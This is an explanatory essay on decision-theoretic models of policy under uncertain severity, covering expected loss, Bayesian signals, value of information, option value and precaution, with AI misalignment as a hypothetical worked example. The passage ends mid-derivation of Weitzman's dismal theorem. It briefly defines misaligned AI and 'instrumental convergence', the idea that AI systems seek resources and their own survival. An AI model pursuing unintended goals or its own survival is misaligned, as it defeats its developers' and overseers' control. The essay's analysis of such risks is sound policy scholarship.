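# Formal models of policy problems whose severity is uncertain and where experts know more than laypeople

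## The parts of the models and a worked example

Governments often have to decide how strongly to act against a problem before anyone knows how much harm it will do. A new virus may fade within weeks or kill millions, and climate change may reduce the world's output slightly or greatly. The ministers and voters who decide usually know less about the danger than virologists, climate scientists or engineers do, so they must rely on expert judgment that they cannot fully check. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have built formal models of this situation. People can use these models to work out which policy follows from a set of beliefs, how far new evidence should change those beliefs, and when to trust someone else's beliefs over their own, but the models cannot show how bad a given problem is.

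### States, policies and losses

Most of these models come from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, and they share a few parts. The first is a set of states, which are the features of the world that the decision-maker cannot control and is unsure about. Here each state is a level of severity, meaning the size of the loss that the problem will cause if the government does nothing. Because severity in this sense does not depend on the policy, the government can assign probabilities to it before choosing. The probabilities it holds before a given piece of evidence arrives are called the prior.

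Each policy has a cost and removes some of the harm. For every pairing of a policy with a severity, the modeller writes down a loss, which is the cost of the policy plus the harm that remains. The expected loss of a policy is the average of its losses, weighted by probability:

expected loss of policy *a* = Σ *p*(*s*) × loss(*a*, *s*)

The sum runs over the possible severities *s*, and *p*(*s*) is the probability of each. The usual rule is to choose the policy with the lowest expected loss. This is the expected-utility rule with the sign reversed, since a loss is a negative utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) credits the best-known version of the expected-utility rule to Leonard Savage. He proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, most of which require consistency, she chooses as if she had a probability for every state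 and a utility for every outcome, and maximised expected utility.

The rule has no separate term for dread. If a society minds one loss of 400 more than four hundred losses of 1, the modeller should enter the single loss as more than 400.

### Why severity needs a distribution

Public debate about a threat tends to focus on whether the threat is real. A yes-or-no answer and a single best guess are both poor inputs to the formula above, because they leave out the unlikely outcomes that may account for most of the expected loss.

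Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, faced this problem when they surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. To measure severity, they had each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, because a single rating would hide how unsure the expert was. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts' average scores clustered around the middle level, "substantial", but they disagreed most about how much probability to put on catastrophe. If the researchers had collected only best guesses, the panel would have looked much more united than it was.

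Disagreement of this kind, confined to the extreme end of the distribution, can be enough to decide a policy. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), the economist Martin Weitzman illustrated such a disagreement with two standard probability curves for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, fitted to agree on moderate outcomes. Both give a 50 percent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 6°C is 6 percent on the "fat-tailed" curve, whose probabilities fall slowly, and 2 percent on the "thin-tailed" one. For at least 10°C, the chances are 1.4 percent and less than one in a million. Evidence about ordinary outcomes does little to settle which curve is right.

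A fat tail matters only if the losses in it are large. Weitzman pointed to a widely used damage formula in which 10°C of warming costs 19 percent of world output. With damages that mild, extreme cases hardly affect the answer, whatever their probability. He described the problem as a race between how fast probabilities decline and how fast damages grow. When human lives are at stake, the damages can be large enough to matter even at quite small probabilities. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head.

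### Signals and epistemic advantage

A signal is an observation or report whose chance of appearing depends on the true severity. A failed safety test is a signal if dangerous systems fail it more often than harmless ones. If both fail equally often, the result is no signal at all, however alarming it looks. The posterior is the set of probabilities that the decision-maker holds after seeing the signal, and Bayes's rule gives it:

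posterior of *s* = *p*(*s*) × chance of the signal given *s* ÷ overall chance of the signal

A posterior becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence.

An expert has an epistemic advantage over someone else if she has signals about severity that the other person lacks, or if she interprets shared evidence more accurately, for instance because she knows how often harmless systems fail the test. In either case she has, in effect, a more informative signal. Her probabilities will be closer to the truth on average, although she may still be wrong in a particular case.

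Experts' advantage on one question may not carry over to another. A survey of AI researchers, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the basic idea in AI safety that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. People who build AI systems clearly know things about them that outsiders do not, but they do not necessarily have better signals about how much harm the systems might do. The survey also found that researchers who were more familiar with such ideas tended to be more concerned, and suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from considered disagreement. That is possible, but people who are already worried are also more likely to seek out the literature, and a correlation cannot distinguish between these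 explanations.

In Savage's scheme, beliefs are about states and desires are about outcomes. The formula for expected loss keeps this division by putting knowledge in the probabilities and values in the losses. Two people with identical probabilities can favour different policies because one of them minds a catastrophe more, or minds the cost of regulation less. An expert on severity has no special standing on how much people should mind each outcome. In practice, an expert's knowledge and values are hard to tell apart because the public often hears only her recommendation, which combines her probabilities with her losses.

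### A worked example: AI misalignment

In this example, a government is unsure how dangerous AI misalignment is. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. All the numbers are hypothetical, chosen to make the reasoning easy to follow rather than to estimate the real danger.

The problem is mild with probability 0.70, serious with probability 0.25 and catastrophic with probability 0.05. If the government does nothing, the losses are 1, 20 and 400 respectively. The unit is arbitrary, since multiplying every loss and cost by the same positive number would not change which policy is best. The government can do nothing, adopt a moderate policy that costs 5 and halves the loss, or adopt a strong policy that costs 30 and reduces the loss by 90 percent.

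| Policy | Mild (0.70) | Serious (0.25) | Catastrophic (0.05) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 20 | 400 | 25.70 |
| Moderate (cost 5, halves the loss) | 5.5 | 15 | 205 | **17.85** |
| Strong (cost 30, removes 90 percent) | 30.1 | 32 | 70 | 32.57 |

For example, in the catastrophic state the moderate policy costs 5 and leaves half of the loss of 400, for a total loss of 205. The moderate policy's expected loss across the three states is 0.70 × 5.5 + 0.25 × 15 + 0.05 × 205 = 17.85. This is the lowest of the three policies, so it is the best choice.

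Catastrophe has a 5 percent chance but accounts for 20 of the 25.7 units that the government can expect to lose by doing nothing. A government that planned for the most likely severity would do nothing, because that is the best response to a mild problem. A government that knew the severity for certain would choose the moderate policy only if the problem were serious. The moderate policy is therefore the best choice beforehand but has a 75 percent chance of looking wrong afterwards. In most of those cases, critics will correctly say that the government spent 5 units to avoid a harm of half a unit.

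The same example shows a limitation of yes-or-no advice. Suppose an adviser reports only whether the problem is "real", meaning serious or worse. If the answer is no, doing nothing is best. If it is yes, expected severity rises to 83.3 and the strong policy is best. Neither answer leads to the moderate policy, which is best for a government that does not yet have the answer.

Saeri and colleagues studied a rough counterpart to the moderate policy. They had experts judge each risk twice, once assuming that governments and companies carry on as now and once assuming that they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. For misalignment, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was 9 percent with those efforts, 8 percentage points lower than without them. The researchers did not ask what the efforts would cost, and they described them so briefly that different experts may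 have had different measures in mind.

### How the choice depends on the chance of catastrophe

The probability of catastrophe is the number in the example that people are most likely to dispute. One can vary it and see when the best policy changes. Call it *p*, and keep mild and serious in the same ratio as before, 70 to 25. If there is no catastrophe, the average severity is then 6, so overall

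expected severity *m* = 6 × (1 − *p*) + 400 × *p* = 6 + 394*p*

Each policy removes a fixed share of the loss, so its expected loss depends only on *m*. It is *m* for doing nothing, 5 + 0.5*m* for the moderate policy and 30 + 0.1*m* for the strong one. The moderate policy overtakes doing nothing when *m* reaches 10, and the strong policy overtakes the moderate one when *m* reaches 62.5. In terms of *p*:

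- below about 1.0 percent, doing nothing is best;
- between about 1.0 and 14.3 percent, the moderate policy is best;
- above about 14.3 percent, the strong policy is best.

The government only has to know where *p* falls relative to the two thresholds. It can choose the right policy without knowing whether *p* is 4 percent or 8 percent, because the policy would be the same. But real disagreement about AI is wider than the gap between the thresholds. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a "skeptical" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 percent and a "concerned" group put it at 25 percent. An existential catastrophe is a different event from the loss of 400 in the example, but if we use the two figures as values of *p*, the skeptical group should do nothing and the concerned group should adopt the strong policy, and each would be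 reasoning correctly from its own probabilities.

Economists have calculated such thresholds in fuller models, and they can be much stricter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates when a planner who cares about everyone's welfare should allow the development of transformative AI, on the optimistic assumption that it would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year. With a moderate aversion to risk and a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the planner should go ahead only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. This figure depends on those assumptions, just as 1.0 and 14.3 percent depend on the stipulated costs and losses.

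A signal can change which policy is best for the government. Suppose a safety test sounds an alarm with probability 0.9 if misalignment is catastrophic and 0.1 if it is mild or serious. After an alarm, Bayes's rule raises the probability of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.045 ÷ 0.14, or about 32 percent, and the strong policy is best. Without an alarm, the probability drops to about 0.6 percent, and doing nothing is best. Even if an expert and a minister started from the same prior and care about the same things, they will therefore disagree about policy if only the expert has seen the result, and showing it to the minister would end the disagreement.

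It would not end a disagreement about values. Someone who counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,200 instead of 400, perhaps because she gives weight to people not yet born, prefers the strong policy at the original 5 percent probability. She has no information that the government lacks, and the two could share every test result and still prefer different policies at that probability.

### Objections to the prior

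The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not act on such estimates, especially when considering costly measures that burden some people more than others, such as restrictions on openly released AI models. It argues that the people who bear the burden deserve an explanation, and that someone's subjective number does not provide one. That demand is fair, but a government that declines to state a probability still ends up with some policy. If it accepts the example's loss figures and does nothing, it is acting as though the chance of catastrophe were below 1 percent, and that position needs defending too. A weakness of this reply is that it takes the losses and costs as given, when in real cases they may be as hard to estimate as the probability.

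Lohn's narrower complaint is that a single probability doesn't show how much is unknown. He compares AI risk to a six-sided die with only three faces seen so far, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star might reasonably be put at one in three, but the evidence is consistent with anything from one starred face to four. He therefore wants experts to state separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against. In the example, the 5 percent might summarise years of testing or it might be a guess. Today's best policy under the expected-loss rule is the same either way, but the two cases differ in how far the next piece of evidence is likely to move the estimate, and so in how much there may be to gain from gathering evidence before choosing a policy.

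### What remains open

Most of the theory is about questions the example leaves open. One is how much the government should pay to run the test before it chooses, which is the value of information. Another is when to act, since some harms and expenses can't be undone and waiting for the result may itself cause losses. The minister may also be unable to interpret the test, and then has to decide whether to defer to the expert. The expert may have a personal stake, such as shares in an AI company or a reputation that depends on past warnings.

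The theory also rests on three assumptions that only evidence can establish. It assumes that experts have better signals about severity, though the record may show that they are only more confident. It assumes that listeners who receive a warning revise their beliefs roughly as Bayes's rule requires, and that governments compare expected losses, though they could as easily wait for visible harm. Researchers have tested the assumption about experts in forecasting tournaments and the one about listeners in surveys and experiments. For governments, the best evidence is what they did about earlier dangers while the severity was still unknown.

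## Theory: what it is worth to learn how bad a problem is

In the example, the government chose the moderate policy without knowing whether AI misalignment was mild, serious or catastrophic. It could instead pay for research before choosing. How much it should be willing to pay depends on how much the research would lower its expected loss. Economists call that reduction the value of information.

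### Perfect information

Suppose that the research would reveal the severity with certainty. The government would do nothing about a mild problem, adopt the moderate policy against a serious one and adopt the strong policy against a catastrophic one. Its losses would be 1, 15 and 70. It does not know in advance which of these it will face, so it weights them by the prior:

0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 15 + 0.05 × 70 = 7.95

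Without the research, its expected loss is 17.85. The difference, 9.90, is the expected value of perfect information. In general,

expected value of perfect information = min over *a* of [Σ *p*(*s*) × loss(*a*, *s*)] − Σ *p*(*s*) × [min over *a* of loss(*a*, *s*)]

where "min over *a*" means the lowest figure that any policy *a* achieves. To the left of the minus sign, the government picks one policy for all severities. To the right, it picks a policy for each severity separately.

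Most of the 9.90 comes from the unlikely catastrophic state, where knowing the severity cuts the loss from 205 to 70. At a probability of 0.05, that reduction is worth 6.75. The other 3.15 comes from not wasting money on a mild problem. The serious state contributes nothing, because the government would have chosen the moderate policy anyway.

No study of misalignment, however good, can be worth more than 9.90 to this government. Analysts often calculate this ceiling before they look at any particular study, so that they can rule out any that cost more.

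### An expert who can be wrong

Real research leaves some doubt. Suppose an honest expert examines the AI systems and reports either alarm or calm. She reports alarm with probability 0.1 if the problem is mild, 0.5 if it is serious and 0.9 if it is catastrophic. The table applies Bayes's rule to each report.

| | Mild | Serious | Catastrophic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 |
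| Prior × chance of alarm | 0.070 | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.24 |
| Posterior after alarm | 0.2917 | 0.5208 | 0.1875 | 1 |
| Prior × chance of calm | 0.630 | 0.125 | 0.005 | 0.76 |
| Posterior after calm | 0.8289 | 0.1645 | 0.0066 | 1 |

After an alarm, the expected losses are 85.71 for doing nothing, 47.85 for the moderate policy and 38.57 for the strong one, so the government adopts the strong policy. After a calm report they are 6.75, 8.38 and 30.68, and it does nothing. It expects an alarm 24 percent of the time, so its expected loss before hearing from her is

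0.24 × 38.57 + 0.76 × 6.75 = 14.39

Her report is therefore worth 17.85 − 14.39 = 3.46, about a third of the value of perfect information. For any signal with possible results *x*,

value of the signal = min over *a* of [Σ *p*(*s*) × loss(*a*, *s*)] − Σ *p*(*x*) × [min over *a* of Σ *p*(*s* given *x*) × loss(*a*, *s*)]

The government gains on average from the expert's report, but not every time. With probability 0.005 the problem is catastrophic and the expert reports calm, and the government then loses 400 instead of the 205 it would have lost without her. More often, in 7 percent of cases, she raises a false alarm about a mild problem, and the government loses 30.1 instead of 5.5.

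### News that changes nothing

Now suppose that the government hears the expert only through a press office that reverses her report one time in five. An alarm from the press office raises the probability of catastrophe from 5 percent to about 11 percent, and a calm report lowers it to about 2 percent. The moderate policy is best whenever expected severity is between 10 and 62.5, and expected severity is 50.8 after an alarm and 12.5 after a calm report. The government therefore chooses the moderate policy either way, so the report is worth nothing to it, even though it changes the probability of catastrophe considerably. The report loses all its value once the press office reverses about 12 percent of reports.

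A signal has value only if some possible result would change the policy. Weak signals that have no value alone can still have value together. One report as unreliable as the press office's would not change the policy, so a government that assessed two such reports separately would buy neither. If their errors are independent, however, the two reports are together worth about 2.2, because the strong policy becomes best if both are alarms and doing nothing becomes best if both are calm.

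### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

The expert's report had a positive value and the press office's version had a value of zero. No free signal could have had a negative value for this government. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets it out in detail. Good was answering a puzzle raised by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor can calculate a horse's probability of winning from the jockey alone or from everything known about the race. Both calculations may be correct, so why should she prefer to bet on the one that uses more evidence?

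Good's answer was that she can expect to do better. His proof is about utilities, but it works in the same way for losses. When a decision-maker sees the signal before choosing, her expected loss is

Σ over *x* of min over *a* of [Σ over *s* of *p*(*s*) × *p*(*x* given *s*) × loss(*a*, *s*)]

When she has to choose without it, her expected loss is

min over *a* of Σ over *x* of [Σ over *s* of *p*(*s*) × *p*(*x* given *s*) × loss(*a*, *s*)]

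The two expressions differ only in the order of "min" and the sum over *x*. A decision-maker who has seen the signal can always take the policy she would have chosen without it, whatever the signal is, which gives her the same expected loss as before. If another policy is better after one of the results, she can switch to it in that case and lower her expected loss. The two expressions are equal only if a single policy is best after every possible result, as with the press office.

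Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Leonard Savage had included one in his 1954 book. Torsell names another predecessor, Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published a closely related argument in 1931, after a year in Cambridge. The Gestapo murdered her in 1942, and later writers overlooked her paper.

### Which signals are better

The press office's version of the report could not be worth more than the original to anyone. One signal is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce it from the other by adding errors unrelated to the severity. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that every decision-maker, whatever her prior and her losses, does at least as well with the original signal as with the garbled one. He also proved the converse, that if one signal is at least as useful as a second in every decision,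 the second is a garbling of the first.

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) describes the same ordering in terms of beliefs. A better signal leaves posteriors more spread out, but their average always equals the prior. An alarm from the expert raises the probability of catastrophe from 5 percent to 18.75 percent, and a calm report lowers it to 0.66 percent. The average of the two, weighted by how often each report occurs, is still 5 percent. A government that expects research to raise its estimate on average should therefore raise the estimate now.

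Blackwell's ordering does not rank many pairs of signals, because neither is a garbling of the other, and which of the two is worth more then depends on the decision. The expert and the safety test from the first section are such a pair. The test sounds an alarm with probability 0.9 if misalignment is catastrophic and 0.1 otherwise. In the example, the test is worth 4.66 and the expert 3.46. But if the strong policy is politically impossible, so that the government can only do nothing or adopt the moderate policy, the test is worth 0.74 and the expert 1.24. The test is good at identifying catastrophes, which matters most when the strong policy is available. The expert can partly tell a serious problem from a mild one, which matters more when the choice is between a moderate response and none.

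### When information does harm

Philosophers have found exceptions to the claim that free information never hurts. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted claim "clearly false" and attributes the exceptions to the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that looking at the evidence does not itself change how well the policies work, and that the decision-maker revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule and then chooses the policy she considers best.

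Governments often fail to meet the condition about looking, because other people see what they learn and react to it. Suppose the expert reports in public, and after an alarm AI companies rush to release their systems before the strong policy takes effect. Alarms come 24 percent of the time, so if each rush adds more than about 14.4 units of loss, the expected loss from rushing exceeds the report's whole value of 3.46. The government would then be better off if nobody had asked the expert, even though her report is free and accurate. It might still gain from hearing her in private.

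Good's result also concerns what decision-makers expect under their own probabilities, which can be wrong. If the expert actually raised alarms 24 percent of the time regardless of severity, a government that trusted her would have an expected loss of 27.35, compared with 17.85 if it ignored the expert.

Information can also look harmful when a government follows a fixed target instead of comparing losses. *Cost-Risk Analysis Reconsidered* (Khabbazan, 2022) discusses this problem for temperature targets, such as keeping warming below 2°C with a given probability. After bad news about the climate, meeting the target may become extremely expensive or impossible, so the calculated value of the news can be negative.

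The same thing happens in the example if the government's rule is to spend as little as possible while keeping the chance of a loss above 100 at or below 10 percent. Before hearing the expert, the government can meet this target by doing nothing, because the chance of catastrophe is only 5 percent. After an alarm the chance is 18.75 percent, and only the strong policy meets the target. The expert's report therefore adds 7.2 to expected spending and, by the rule's own measure, makes the government worse off. Yet the expected loss, including the harm that remains, falls from 25.70 to 14.39. The fault is in the rule, which counts the cost of prevention but leaves out harm that is unlikely enough.

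### Waiting to learn

So far the government has learned before any harm occurred. Usually research takes time, and the problem does damage in the meantime. Let *f* be the fraction of the untreated loss that people suffer before the severity becomes known. If the government waits, it bears this part of the loss in full. It then learns the severity and chooses the best policy for what remains, at the same cost as before. For *f* up to one half, the total losses are

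- 1 if the problem is mild, since the government never acts;
- 15 + 10*f* if it is serious, since half of the later harm is still avoidable;
- 70 + 360*f* if it is catastrophic, since the strong policy now comes too late for a share *f* of the harm.

The expected loss from waiting, under the prior, is 7.95 + 20.5*f*. Committing to the moderate policy at the start has an expected loss of 17.85, so waiting is better if *f* is below about 0.48. This threshold assumes that waiting reveals the severity for certain. If waiting reveals only the expert's report of alarm or calm, the threshold falls to about 0.19.

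Economists first studied such delays in decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) analyzed projects whose environmental costs are uncertain and irreversible, and concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity to some degree. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. In *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) explained the argument using a tract of land that its owner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the owner learns how much preservation and development are worth, but she can use this information to choose between them only if she has not already developed the land.

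Her advantage from having kept the choice open is

option value = average of [the better of preserving and developing] − the better of [average value of preserving, average value of developing]

This can't be negative, for the same reason that free information can't hurt Good's decision-maker. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older concept that depended on dislike of risk. According to Fisher, *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann 1989) showed that it is a value of information, conditional on not developing the land in the first period. Some of Hanemann's conclusions need modifying when the owner can develop part of the land instead of all or none of it.

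A worked example in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, shows where the gain from learning comes from. An owner who decides now to preserve a forest for ever gets a total of 320 if its ecological value proves high and 60 if it proves low. Clearing it in the second period instead gives a total of 140. If she waits to learn the value before deciding, she can keep the forest if the value is high and clear it if it is low, so she gets either 320 or 140.

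In the misalignment example, waiting raises the government's expected loss through delay and lowers it through learning. When *f* = 0.2, a government that delayed and learned nothing would adopt the moderate policy late, and its expected loss would rise by 2.57. Learning the severity before acting then lowers the expected loss by 8.37, so the net gain from waiting is 5.80. Fisher's formula for option value corresponds to the 8.37, while the OECD chapter prefers to use the term for the net gain. Anyone comparing estimates of option value from different studies therefore needs to know which of the two each study reports.

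Researchers have seldom measured option value for environmental decisions. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to other countries. In a small survey about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, by contrast, the chance to spend a year learning more before deciding was worth over 75 percent of what people would pay for the improvements. We can't infer much from either result about dangers such as pandemics or AI, where far more harm may occur during the wait.

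### Acting now and revising later

Governments can nearly always do something now and change it later, an option that the comparison between waiting and committing leaves out. Suppose the government immediately pays 5 for the moderate policy, which halves the harm from the start. When it learns the severity, it can keep this policy or pay another 30 to replace it with the strong one. It gets no refund if the problem turns out to be mild.

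Its expected loss is then 11.35 + 8*f*. Waiting is still better if *f* is below about 0.27, because the government might save the 5 altogether. Above that, acting first is better. At *f* = 0.4, for example, the expected losses are:

| Plan | Expected loss at *f* = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| Commit to the moderate policy | 17.85 |
| Wait, then choose | 16.15 |
| Adopt the moderate policy, then revise | **14.55** |

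If the government considered only the plans in the first two rows, it would wait, and it would be wrong to.

The result is even clearer if policies have running costs that the government can stop paying at any time. The government then has no reason to hold back, and until it learns more, it should follow the policy that is best given its current beliefs. Here that is the moderate policy, however short the wait. Waiting is attractive because the government cannot recover part of the cost, so it is often worth designing policies that are cheap to cancel. A permit that expires after two years, or a safety rule with a review date, may be better than a permanent version with the same total cost.

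Some early measures are worth taking mainly for what people learn from them. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models companies that can deploy AI fully, run a limited pilot or wait, and finds that a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. Governments face a harder version of this choice when deploying AI is a way to find out how dangerous it is, because they may find out through harm to the public.

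### Does the prospect of learning favour more action or less?

People who oppose regulation often argue that we should wait because we will soon know more. Arrow and Fisher's result suggests the opposite, because knowledge is worth less once we have lost the thing it was about. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad 1996) covers both arguments for pollutants that accumulate. A society that expects to learn may want to emit less today, in case the damage proves permanent, but it may also want to invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment proves unnecessary and the money can't be recovered. Which argument is stronger depends on the sizes of the two irreversible losses and on how soon people learn. In the misalignment example with a small *f*, the government loses more by spending 5 or 30 unnecessarily than by suffering a little early harm, so it does less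 now if it expects to learn.

Even if prevention involved no sunk costs, the prospect of learning would not always favour more of it, because past decisions affect future welfare as well as future choices. Larry Epstein gave a general test in 1980. It is based on how much an extra unit of the risky activity today would change future welfare, and how that change depends on future beliefs. If the relationship is concave, so that spreading the beliefs out lowers the average change, better information calls for less of the activity today, and if it is convex, for more. The test is correct but hard to apply, because the relationship can be concave or convex for a pollutant that accumulates.

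Gollier and colleagues worked out when it is concave. In their model, people consume a possibly toxic good in two periods. The damage in the second period is proportional to that period's consumption plus whatever share of the first period's consumption is still in the environment or the body. They asked which of two societies should consume less in the first period if both have the same prior about toxicity but expect different amounts of scientific progress.

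Better science has two opposing effects on how much people consume now. It lets people manage the risk well later, so they can expect to be better off, and this makes them more willing to consume now. But it also makes their later consumption more uncertain, because it will depend on what scientists discover, and cautious people respond by consuming less now.

The balance depends on two properties of the utility function *v*, which measures how much people value consumption. Risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′ and measures how much they dislike a gamble. Prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″ and measures how much more they save when their future income becomes riskier. If the risk is small, or if toxicity has only two possible levels, better science calls for less consumption at the start if and only if

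prudence > 2 × risk aversion

For the utility functions that economists use most, which have constant relative risk aversion *γ*, the condition is that *γ* is below 1. If *γ* is exactly 1, utility is logarithmic and the prospect of better science doesn't change optimal consumption at the start. If *γ* is above 1, that prospect raises optimal consumption at the start.

In a numerical example with *γ* = 0.5, Gollier and colleagues found that moving from no information to fairly good information cuts initial consumption from 10 to 4. It falls further, to less than 2, if the harm is also irreversible, meaning that people cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. With *γ* = 2, information and irreversibility have opposite effects on initial consumption, and more information sometimes lowers it and sometimes raises it.

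This result is hard to turn into a simple rule. The estimates of *γ* that Gollier and colleagues cite range from 0.1 to 100. They suggest that some early climate models found that learning hardly mattered because the modellers had assumed logarithmic utility, for which the effect is zero. They also proved that, for any utility function outside a fairly narrow family, better science justifies more restraint for some risks and less for others.

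The type of uncertainty also affects when a government acts. In *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023), a government chooses when to make a permanent cut in pollution, while the social and economic costs of pollution fluctuate around an unknown trend. The government waits longer if the random fluctuations are larger, as the standard theory of investment predicts. But if the possible trends are further apart, so that there is more to learn about the trend, it acts earlier on average.

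### An estimate for climate sensitivity

Economists have put a dollar value on learning how severe climate change will be. The main unknown is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. *The value of information about solar geoengineering* (Harding, Belaia and Keith, 2022) estimates that learning its exact value in 2020 would have been worth about $18 trillion.

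They used an extended version of DICE, a widely used model that combines a simple climate model with a model of the world economy. They built a probability distribution for climate sensitivity from published evidence and reduced it to five representative values. They first ran the model without learning, so that a single planner for the whole world had to choose one climate policy for all five values. They then ran it with learning, which let the planner choose a separate policy for each value from the date of the discovery. The value of information is the difference between the two runs in expected world consumption from 2020 to 2200, discounted at 3 percent a year. This is the same calculation as the step from 17.85 to 7.95 in the misalignment example, with consumption in place of losses.

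The figure falls to about $6 trillion if the planner can also use solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). Geoengineering would reduce the damage if sensitivity is high, so knowing that in advance would be worth less. The value also falls the later the discovery comes, because some of the damage and spending will already have happened.

Imperfect knowledge may still be worth a lot. Harding and colleagues studied a different unknown, how well geoengineering would work, and calculated that reducing the uncertainty by a third by 2030 would be worth about $4.5 trillion, roughly half the value of removing it completely. The press office's report, by contrast, was worth nothing, even though it changed beliefs a lot. The likely reason is that a planner who can adjust emissions by small amounts will respond to news that would not make a government switch from one of three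 policies to another.

These estimates depend heavily on how the modeller describes the harm. Using an ordinary damage function, Khabbazan valued perfect knowledge of climate sensitivity at only 0.08 to 0.1 percent of welfare. The value rose to between 1.2 and 1.6 percent when he replaced the damages with a penalty for exceeding 2°C, and fell almost to zero with a revised version of the penalty. The value also depends on people using the information. Chris Hope of Cambridge Judge Business School estimated that halving the uncertainty about a related measure of near-term warming would be worth about $10.3 trillion, but he accepted that the world would gain this only if it adjusted its emissions accordingly (Cambridge Judge Business School, *The value of climate change research*, 2015).

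Scientists may also learn more slowly than such models assume, especially if the problem is severe. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses simulated observations to estimate how quickly scientists could learn the climate's sensitivity. They may be able to estimate it well by the end of the century if it is low, but if it is high, even 80 more years of data would not be enough, because much of the warming would come from the slow response of the oceans.

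A delay of this kind weakens the case for waiting more than its average length would suggest. In the misalignment example, waiting adds 20.5*f* to the expected loss, and 18*f* of that comes from the catastrophic state. Committing to the moderate policy at the start would be better than waiting if a catastrophic problem became recognisable only after more than 55 percent of its harm had occurred, even if a mild or serious problem could be recognised at once.

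## Theory: when uncertainty justifies precaution

If a government cannot learn in time how severe a problem is, it has to act without knowing. Precaution means acting against a harm before its severity is established. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version of the precautionary principle is hard to dispute, but it does not specify how much a government should spend.

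Theorists have argued for strong precaution in three ways. Some keep the ordinary expected-loss rule and point to a small chance of extreme severity. Others add an aversion to ambiguity, which is uncertainty where people accept no single probability distribution as the right one. A third group sets probabilities aside and compares policies by their worst outcomes. In the misalignment example, these approaches can lead to different policies even when everyone agrees on the losses.

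### When the tail decides

The government in the example is already taking precautions when it follows the expected-loss rule, since it adopts the moderate policy mainly because of a catastrophe with a 5 percent chance. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, found a similar pattern for climate change. Around half or more of the expected loss comes from outcomes in the range that the UN's climate panel labels "extremely unlikely", meaning a probability of 5 percent or less. He notes that most of the risks people insure against, such as a car crash, are just as unlikely.

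The rule works well as long as the modeller can say where the tail ends. Suppose there are states worse than the catastrophic one, with losses of 4,000, 40,000 and so on, each ten times as large as the one before and one-twentieth as likely. These states add 10, then 5, then 2.5 and so on to the expected loss from doing nothing, which rises from 25.7 towards a limit of about 45.7. The moderate policy is best no matter where the list stops.

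If each loss is one-tenth as likely as the one before, every new state adds 20. The moderate policy is then best if the list stops at 4,000, and the strong policy if it stops at 40,000. If the list never stops, the expected loss is infinite under all three policies, so the rule cannot rank them.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) shows that limited knowledge can produce a tail of this kind, a result Weitzman named the dismal theorem. His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and *C* in the future, after subtracting climate damage. The growth of consumption, *y* = ln *C*, follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a known mean *μ* and a standard deviation *s*. People have constant relative risk aversion *γ*, so an extra unit of future consumption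 is worth *C*^(−*γ*), or e^(−*γy*), to them.

Weitzman asked how much people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. Apart from a discount factor, the answer is the average of e^(−*γy*). If people know *s*, this average is finite:

average of e^(−*γy*) = exp(−*γμ* + ½*γ*²*s*²)

In his model, however, they have to estimate *s* from *n* past observations. They start with a prior for *s* proportional to *s*^(−*k*), which favours no particular scale and never quite rules out very large values. After seeing the data, they average the normal curves for all possible values of *s*, giving more weight to the values that fit better. The result is Student's *t* curve:

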